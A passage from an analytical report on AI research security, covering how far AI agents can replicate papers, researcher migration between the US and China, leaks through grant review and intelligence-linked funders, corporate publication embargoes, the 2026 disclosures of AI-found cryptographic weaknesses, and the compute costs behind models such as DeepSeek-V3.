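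The team matched the steps to Collins's categories, with step 2 recovering relational knowledge, step 3 somatic and step 4 collective. It measured success by the gap between the results of the official code and those of the agent's code:

gap = difference between the two scores ÷ the larger score

If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. On 40 papers released after the start of 2025, the agent's average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system. The agent's gap ranged from 3% in long-term forecasting to 25% in anomaly detection. More than 70% of the first-draft code in two of the fields came from related papers.

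The team also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In recommendation systems, the gap rose from about 11% to 50% without the run-and-repair step and to 37% without the collected tricks. Trial and error therefore contributed the most, as it had for the ByteDance team that filled in the missing details of DeepSeek's recipe.

The study by Li and colleagues is good evidence that software can recover much of what authors could have written down but didn't, but it is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge as a whole. They define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can't make from the paper alone but can make with related code, test runs and the experience of similar papers. Anything the agent still can't work out falls outside this definition, so the study doesn't measure how much is left. They also count debugging as "somatic" knowledge, but Collins used that term for bodily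 skill, which debugging doesn't require.

The papers came from recommendation systems, time series and graph learning, where experiments are fairly small and many groups post code. But the code most closely related to training a leading language model belongs to other companies that don't publish it either, and one test run may cost millions of dollars. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, found that agents did worse on newer papers, and worst on those about language. They suspect that the models' training data contains less about recent work, and that recent experiments are harder to shrink to a small budget without losing their point.

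### Skill that a model can learn

Falck and colleagues' main experiment is the more important one for research security. They trained a fairly small open model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, to direct a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. Each of the 242 training tasks required the small model to recreate a figure that the researchers had removed from a paper, and a language model graded the attempts. The pair scored 8% better than GPT-5.5 alone on scientific papers from fields that the training tasks didn't cover.

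They then tried to get the same gain from written advice. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read GPT-5.5's attempts and the grader's comments and rewrote its instructions. The final instructions correctly described what the agent was doing wrong, but they barely helped. The small model had learned something from practice that the advice didn't convey, which is close to what Polanyi meant.

The gain was modest, and the tasks allowed only an hour on part of one chip. But a model that acquires such a skill can be copied as a file, which is much quicker than one person teaching another. If a laboratory trained a model on years of its own experiments, the model might absorb some of what its best engineers know, and anyone who stole the weights would get that knowledge too. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI already leave more and more of the work of running experiments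 to agents, but still decide for themselves which results to trust.

Agents still seem weakest at that judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. They also thought of much the same hypotheses as the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The human authors rejected both resulting papers.

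An AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human authors found, but it listed the serious ones among a lot of minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a related problem: Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Someone who works in the field knows without looking it up that everybody does this. Both failures show a lack of what Collins calls collective knowledge.

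Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since, so it would be risky to assume that this gap will last. For now, agents remove much of the barrier caused by careless or incomplete writing, but much less of the barrier caused by inexperience with large, expensive runs.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

If judgement still travels mainly with people, it matters where they learned it. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 authors of five DeepSeek papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent some time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

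Zegart and Johnston describe this as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. The data support that for some researchers, but they also suggest that DeepSeek could find most of its staff in China. The affiliations in publication records don't show what a person learned. A year in an American mathematics department would look much like a year on OpenAI's training team, though only the second would teach someone how to rescue a large training run.

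China was training many more AI researchers in 2022 than in 2019, and keeping more of them. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS and counted roughly the top fifth as elite. Over those three years, the share of this elite group with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%.

Leading Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were (*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). At most 13 of them had therefore taken their know-how to China in about six years.

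### Moves and visits

A few well-placed people may still matter more than the totals suggest. Wu Yonghui, who had spent many years at Google, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yao had earlier helped to devise ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Li and colleagues used ReAct in their agents, as did Salunkhe and colleagues. Although anyone could learn the method from the paper, Tencent could get Yao's experience of working inside OpenAI only by hiring Yao.

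But one hire doesn't make a company a leader. Tencent's HY3 came last of the ten agents in the test by Wu, Tu and colleagues, though that is a narrow measure of what Yao brought. Experienced researchers also need colleagues and enough chips to use what they know. The particular secrets they carry go out of date within months after they leave an employer, but their judgement probably lasts for years.

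American companies also gain when researchers move. The New York Times reported that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced a new superintelligence team in 2025 were born in China. The Chinese government seems to worry about losing know-how this way. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

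Visiting scholars are harder to assess, because they may take home anything from a finished paper to the habits of a whole laboratory. Collins studied one case in which visits clearly made the difference. Russian physicists had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could repeat the result. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, but their exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after visiting Moscow and hosting a member of the Moscow team. Collins thought the two groups also had to learn to trust each other.

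In that case, the West needed the visit. An American group that turns visitors away also loses the chance to learn from them. In AI, a visitor to a university group that posts its code, as Ai2 does, would learn little that a careful reader couldn't. Someone who spent a year working on a large training run would learn much more, but the companies that do the largest runs have their own reasons not to invite visitors.

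### Qian Xuesen and the cost of exclusion

Donovan argues that keeping out or expelling foreign researchers to protect know-how can give that know-how to the country it was meant to be kept from. In the 1950s, the United States suspected Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, of supporting the Chinese Communist Party. It detained and then deported him, and he went on to build China's ballistic missile and space programmes.

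US officials had kept Qian in the country for about five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. What he knew about particular American rockets may have done so, but he still knew how to organise a rocket programme and train engineers, which China badly needed.

Deporting one AI researcher today would probably help China much less than deporting Qian did in 1955. China then had hardly anyone who could do his job, while DeepSeek could recruit most of its researchers from Chinese universities.

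Donovan's other historical example is weaker. Erdal Arıkan left the United States for Turkey, according to Donovan because of a lack of American support for long-term mathematical research. About two decades later, he invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data that Huawei built into its 5G technology. He published the discovery openly, so Huawei could have read it wherever he lived. The United States may have lost a talented researcher, but he took no know-how about polar codes with him, because he hadn't invented them yet.

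Donovan points out that when an American agency turns down a grant applicant over foreign ties, the applicant still has the idea and can look for money elsewhere. A refusal on security grounds may even suggest that the idea is worth something to a foreign military.

Some researchers leave the United States without taking their know-how to a rival. Donovan's list of recent losses includes Kai Chen, an OpenAI researcher who moved to Canada after being refused a green card. Chen planned to keep working for OpenAI from Vancouver, so the company stood to keep the know-how. Donovan also lists Yi Shouliang, a carbon-capture specialist whose American employer did lose the know-how when Yi moved to China.

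The argument is much stronger for people who already work in an American laboratory than for those who have yet to arrive. The United States may lose a good researcher by refusing a student a visa, but this doesn't send any laboratory's know-how abroad. Someone with ten years' experience of training large models takes a great deal of it with them when they are driven out. If a policy pushed even 20 of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie study to China, it would send more experienced people there than ordinary departures did in six years.

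## Access to results before publication

A rival can learn about a result before publication without hiring anyone. Knowing someone who reviewed the grant application, funded the work or heard an early talk about it may be enough. The value of early access depends mostly on how long the result takes to become public, which in AI is often not very long.

### From proposal to preprint

Suppose a US university group applies to the National Science Foundation for funding to test a new way of training language models. The foundation tries to answer within about six months. The scientists who review the application read the idea, the plan and any early results, usually long before a paper exists. The head starts below are rough estimates for such a project.

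| Who sees it | What they see | Head start on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Grant reviewers and agency staff | The idea, the plan, early results | One to three years |
| Collaborators | Nearly everything, including failed runs | Months to a year or more |
| Visitors | What the group shows them, and what they overhear | Up to several months |
| Funder | Progress reports, sometimes drafts or data | Weeks to a year or more |
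| Seminar audiences | The main result and a few details | Weeks to months |
| Peer reviewers | The full paper, sometimes the code | None to about six months |
| Preprint readers | The full paper | None |

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. Preprints are normal in AI, and they have removed most of the advantage peer reviewers had in seeing results early. Authors submitted papers to the 2025 NeurIPS conference by 15 May, received decisions on 18 September and began presenting on 2 December. A reviewer could therefore see a paper up to 201 days before someone who waited for the conference. But NeurIPS lets authors post preprints during review, and reviewers have no head start on a paper posted the day it is submitted. ICLR, another leading conference, puts every submission online during review.

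DeepSeek's R1 paper was public for about eight months before *Nature* published its longer version, so the only details the journal's reviewers saw before the public did were those DeepSeek added.

Preprints make a grant reviewer's head start less valuable. Several groups are usually working on any promising idea in AI, and one of them may post it before the reviewer has done much with it. Someone who hears a result at a seminar three weeks before the preprint appears barely has time to set up an experiment.

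### Breaches of confidential review

The best-documented breaches are in medicine. In August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told thousands of research institutions in a letter that some grant reviewers had shared confidential information with others, including, in some cases, foreign entities. In April 2019 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas moved to dismiss three scientists after NIH raised concerns about undisclosed foreign ties and the confidentiality of its reviews.

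*Science* reported in June 2020 that NIH had investigated 189 scientists, most over ties to China. About 70% had failed to disclose a foreign grant, while only 5%, about nine people, had broken peer review rules. The true share could be higher, because reviewers who leak a grant application may well be harder to catch than scientists who leave a grant off a form.

No public case appears to show a reviewer of AI papers passing an unpublished one to a foreign government. AI conferences have had other breaches. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described "collusion rings", whose members wanted publications. They told one another which anonymous papers were theirs, volunteered to review them and recommended acceptance. In November 2025 a fault in OpenReview, the website that many AI conferences use, exposed the names of anonymous authors and reviewers, which embarrassed reviewers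 but revealed little, if any, science.

Reviewers who paste manuscripts into chatbots may be a more common source of leaks. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Some of those reviewers presumably gave the model the paper too. In 2023, NIH banned its reviewers from using such tools because they would be sending confidential applications to an outside company. For an AI paper, that company might be a direct competitor, although it would have to search its customers' conversations to benefit.

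People also have more reason to leak a medical application than most AI papers. It may contain years of unpublished laboratory results, and an early reader may have time to file a patent.

### A funder with its own questions

A funder, unlike a reviewer, can choose the research question. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund academic research that would make the ministry better at spying, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). More than 100 academics had contributed to its projects, whose topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

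China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and accused British intelligence of undermining research cooperation.

MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. Muncaster (2026) explains in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* that some may not have known who was paying, because the institute had funded a Chinese research project they were contributing to.

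Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, found three papers that the institute had funded. An intelligence service may gain from funding papers that anyone can read, because the research might not have been done without its money. A funder can also request a better way of hiding data in pictures without saying why it wants one, see which attempts fail, and ask the researchers questions long before they publish.

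China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes the grants as payment for access to the research. MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence, but outsiders can't check this. The Sheffield papers confirm that the institute paid for research with a British collaborator, but they don't show what happened to the results.

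The warning also changed the academics' legal position. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to materially help a foreign intelligence service if you ought reasonably to know that you are doing so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that anyone who works on the institute's projects can now be expected to know. MI5 advised universities to trace the money behind their Chinese collaborations, but Wonkhe notes that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that even with one it would be very hard to find the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funds.

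Rules about publication wouldn't have covered this, because the funder would still have picked the problem and seen the work first even if the academics had posted every paper.

### Embargoes at AI companies

Companies can keep outsiders away from unfinished work much more easily than universities can, and some now also delay publishing finished work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer paper, the 2017 paper in which Google described the design behind nearly all current language models. Google DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing. That October, The Information reported that Meta had added another layer of review for papers from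 FAIR, its long-established research group.

A six-month embargo gives a company time to put a method into its products before competitors can read about it. But a head start on one paper is worth far less than a six-month lead in all areas, and it ends as soon as another group publishes the same idea. Outsiders quickly matched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which suggests that many methods may not stay secret for six months.

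When Google delays publication, it loses some checking by outsiders, who try published methods on different models and data and often find that they work less well. Google has enough staff to repeat its own experiments, but those staff share the same code and probably many of the same assumptions.

A strict embargo can also lead researchers to leave the company. A former researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Researchers use papers to show other employers what they can do, so an embargo may drive away the ones who care most about their reputation. If they take their know-how to a competitor, the company could lose more than it would have by publishing.

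Researchers who keep a result secret can also lose credit for it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified, but about four years later, in 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered essentially the same system, which became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997.

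### Voluntary review in the 1980s

Secrets in cryptography can last much longer than that. By 1974, IBM engineers designing an American encryption standard knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and agreed with the US National Security Agency (NSA) to keep it quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. For about 16 years, anyone who knew the method could test ciphers in a way the public could not.

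By the late 1970s university researchers were publishing serious work on codes, and the NSA worried about losing its advantage. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society, warning that an upcoming conference might break export law. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later opened talks with universities. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education proposed a trial in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts. The agency could ask for changes and give its reasons, but the authors would remain free to publish. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

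Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, and others ignored the scheme. The agency seldom objected to what it received. The scheme was mild enough for many academics to tolerate, but it could not stop a researcher who wanted to publish a dangerous result.

Compulsory secrecy also had problems. In early 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered Shamir and two colleagues to keep a new method of proving one's identity secret. They were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and already presented it abroad. The government soon withdrew the order.

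### The cryptography findings of 2026

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

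According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, three companies, including Anthropic and Google, paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google had practically stopped in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the new "post-quantum" encryption, designed to resist future quantum computers, depends on these problems. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, while The Record reported that the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, judged that the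 attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. She added that the attack did not improve the known attacks with ordinary computers on the main lattice systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

Two days later the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had also privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

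Many people confused the secret findings with the published papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian tried to separate the two and complained that the public had to work from "breadcrumbs". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, put out one statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian understood that the outside experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to the findings if they spoke. According to Geo News, the announcement set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Traders had no way to tell whether the fall was justified.

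On 5 December the two companies gave their own account in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

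The companies did not mention a pause. They even cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The lattice papers suggest that any pause either did not cover all cryptography or did not apply to work the company had already finished.

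Reuters also learned of possible rules that would go much further than the 1981 scheme. The NSA might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and demand a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Disclosure and discovery

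Goldwasser objects to slowing the research that produces discoveries, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. She supports holding back the details of a discovery while experts work out what it threatens and how to fix it. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a standard one among cryptographers.

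The joint statement offers some support for this. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which would be unlikely if such discoveries depended on rare luck. This doesn't prove that a Chinese laboratory will soon find them too, because both companies were using unreleased models, and the attacks they thought plausible would take a great deal of compute.

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. It would be too simple to conclude that the company lost two-thirds of its lead, because the 90 days refer to the general ability of models on sale, and a Chinese group would also have to point its best model at the right problem. But a pause lets others catch up in a way that keeping finished work secret does not. The company also learns less about what its own models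 can do, which it needs to know before it releases them.

The government's warning also revealed that AI can find weaknesses in encryption that people use every day, and that these weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards. The older systems those standards are meant to replace, including RSA, are an obvious place to start looking, although neither the companies nor the government has said which systems they mean. The warning is another existence proof, and the authorities issued it knowing that it would give attackers a hint, because they thought it would help defenders more.

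### Dangerous results and useful ones

An embargo on a better training method keeps it from rivals and so protects the developer's lead. Google, for example, would lose some of its lead if a competitor learned its method. An embargo on a cryptographic weakness also protects people outside the industry, because criminals who learn how to break common encryption may rob banks and hospitals that have no way to keep them out.

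Potential victims can also use the delay to switch to encryption that doesn't have the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Once most important systems have switched, cryptographers can publish the attack and learn from it. Such a delay has a natural end and a purpose that outsiders can check, whereas a commercial embargo ends when the company decides it has benefited enough.

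Software companies already disclose security flaws privately before publishing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes the details. That would be far too short for a result that breaks widely used encryption, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Delaying publication also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later. Only a faster switch to new encryption limits that harm, which is a good reason to warn people early even if the method stays secret.

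Defenders rarely need to know the method behind a dangerous result. A bank, for example, can change its encryption once it knows that the old kind is weak. A dangerous result can therefore often be useful even if researchers publish only an outline at first and hold back the details for a time. An advantageous result, such as a new training method, loses most of its usefulness if the details are withheld, because engineers have to know what the method is to benefit from it.

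The test is harder to apply to AI research than to AI products. A technique that improves a model's general mathematical ability may also make it better at finding weaknesses in encryption, and nobody would know whether it did until they tried it. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute want such risks assessed before publication. For most AI papers, an assessment would probably identify a competitive advantage but no particular person or group who would be harmed.

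Whoever carries out the assessment sees the results before publication. The NSA protects American systems, but it is also the country's main code-breaking agency, and seeing every new weakness first would give it time to use some of them against foreign targets. Its December warning is evidence that it does tell defenders about weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. Foreign researchers have less reason to be reassured. One of the Reuters sources said that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then no longer be allowed to read it.

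## Access to computing power

Someone who sees a training method before anyone else still needs machines to run it on. DeepSeek published the architecture and main settings of V3, the model that R1 was built on, and used 2.788 million chip-hours to train it. A university group with 64 of the same chips could copy every published setting, but the training would take about five years.

Developers also need compute before the final training run, to test which data and settings work, and afterwards, to serve the model to users. R1's weights take up roughly 670 gigabytes, and the chips DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so loading a single copy requires at least nine chips. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from.

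A government can refuse to license chips years after an idea is published, even though it can't withdraw the paper. A data centre's operator can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. Neither can take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

When R1 came out, many people took DeepSeek's low costs as proof that chips no longer mattered much. The cost figure they quoted comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

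| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The whole job, about 2.8 million chip-hours, would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. That total is believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size and training data.

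DeepSeek said plainly that the total left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also left out salaries and the cost of preparing the data. In post-training, V3 learned from the answers of an early reasoning model in the R1 series, and 5,000 hours can hardly include the training of that model. (DeepSeek later put the training of the finished R1, on top of V3, at about 147,000 hours, or $294,000.)

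The best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. They believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted them.

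If that estimate is right, the whole fleet could in principle have supplied V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in less than three days. DeepSeek never confirmed the estimate, and the fund also used the chips for trading. But even a much smaller fleet would have left DeepSeek plenty of machine time for experiments. Patel and colleagues cite the example of multi-head latent attention, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it answers, which took a team several months to develop.

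Renting the chips to repeat V3's final training run would cost about $5.6 million, assuming the full recipe was already known and nothing went wrong. The hundreds of millions bought the machines on which DeepSeek could work out that recipe and do all its other work. The case is therefore poor evidence that a group without many chips could do the same.

DeepSeek's work shows that a company can partly work around restrictions on hardware. To comply with the first US controls on chip exports, Nvidia designed the H800 with slower communication between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that made these chips calculate while they exchanged data, so they spent little time waiting.

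### The experiments behind a final run

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research.

Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. For OpenAI's 2024 models, a leaked recipe could save a rival up to $4.5 billion of the $5 billion spent, although some of that money went on research for later models, and the rival would have to repeat some tests on its own machines. A leak of this kind gives the most help to a group that can afford the final training run but not the experiments that came before it.

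Developers who follow a public recipe still have to do some testing, as Ai2's work on Olmo 3 shows. To choose the learning rate for one stage of fine-tuning, Ai2 tried four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That used 36,864 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour. Ai2 says the best settings must be found again for each base model because post-training theory cannot yet predict them. Another stage should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

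Spending on compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that includes the cost of serving customers.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Even a group that can afford to run a new method may gain less from it than a large company would. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10 units of compute to match an old one that uses 80, its compute-equivalent gain is 8. They let this gain vary with the amount of compute, whereas earlier studies had usually treated it as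 fixed.

1. They took a small Transformer, the design Google published in 2017, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most components gave a gain of less than 2. All the tested changes together, including the move to Transformers from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.
2. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. When they set a harder target for the loss, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times.
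3. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. There the Transformer's advantage came to 352 times.
4. They calculated the effect of the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. At the same scale it added a factor of 3.7.

The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues would expect from hardware over a decade.

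I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments that used a tiny fraction of the compute of a 2023 model, and a modest error in the slope of either trend would change it a lot. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study didn't test training data and covered innovations only through 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind R1.

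This finding means that the same leaked secret can be worth more to readers with more computing power. A small group that learned of the Transformer early would have gained a factor of about eight, while a company training at 2023 scale would have gained a factor of hundreds. The small group might not even have noticed that the idea was important. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may help large models but do little for small ones, or even harm them.

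*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this as a formula, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose a group with *T* = 10 steals a set of methods that raises *A* from 10 to 100. Its capability stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use them. For a group with *T* = 100, the same theft raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. The benefit of real methods rarely depends this sharply on compute. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers who expect to stay short of chips would presumably look for different ones.

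### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated four influences on the models' scores on a broad knowledge test: training compute, progress shared across the field, each company's own methods, and factors specific to a single model.

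At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score on the test fell by a factor of 50 in about two years.

This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models had gained little, but the two studies measured different things. Gundlach's team mostly studied network design, while Mertens and colleagues compared finished models, so their figures also include gains from better data and "teacher" models. Patel and Han's experiments, in which data saved far more compute than model design, fit this explanation. A group with few chips may therefore gain more from a good dataset, or from distilling a larger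 model, than from a secret about architecture.

Some of the apparent efficiency also comes from compute that isn't counted. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. But Microsoft trained many of its small models on text generated by larger models, and the small models' totals don't include the compute used for those larger models.

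*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute eventually catch up to any given level of ability, as long as some progress continues to spread through the field. Secrecy can slow them down, but it would have to stop all shared progress to keep them from catching up. A chip shortage can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier while it lasts, but it only delays when the rival reaches a particular level.

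### Compute for researchers

Some people can train models without buying or renting chips commercially. Universities run their own clusters, cloud companies give researchers free credits, and governments pay for national machines. The US National Science Foundation has led a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since 2024. Researchers at American institutions can apply to it for computing time, some of which is donated by companies.

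Most of these allocations are small, but a few projects have had a lot of compute. The table uses figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

| Model | Who trained it | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | A company | 2,048 | 2.8 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Ai2, a non-profit institute | 1,024 | 1.4 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | 4,096 | 6 million |
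| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | A company | 512 | 0.26 million |

The Swiss project ran on a public research machine and used more than twice the hours reported for V3. Gundlach and colleagues ran much smaller experiments on MIT's SuperCloud cluster, with models of at most 29 million parameters.

A foreign group can use such machines without moving any chips, either through a visitor with an account or through a joint project in which one partner designs the experiments and the other runs them. Eight chips running for a month provide 5,760 chip-hours, about 1/480 of what V3 needed but slightly more than its post-training reportedly used. That is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but enough to fine-tune an open one or to test an idea before using scarce chips on it at home.

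Research computing helps a rival with experiments far more often than with final training runs. A computing centre can see who used its machine and for how long, and it can reject an unusually large request, but it can't easily tell whether an ordinary-looking experiment will be useful to another laboratory.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Commercial providers rent out much more computing power than most research accounts offer, and for years US export law did not restrict these rentals. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that, under the Commerce Department's earlier advisory opinions, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still use one in a data centre abroad.

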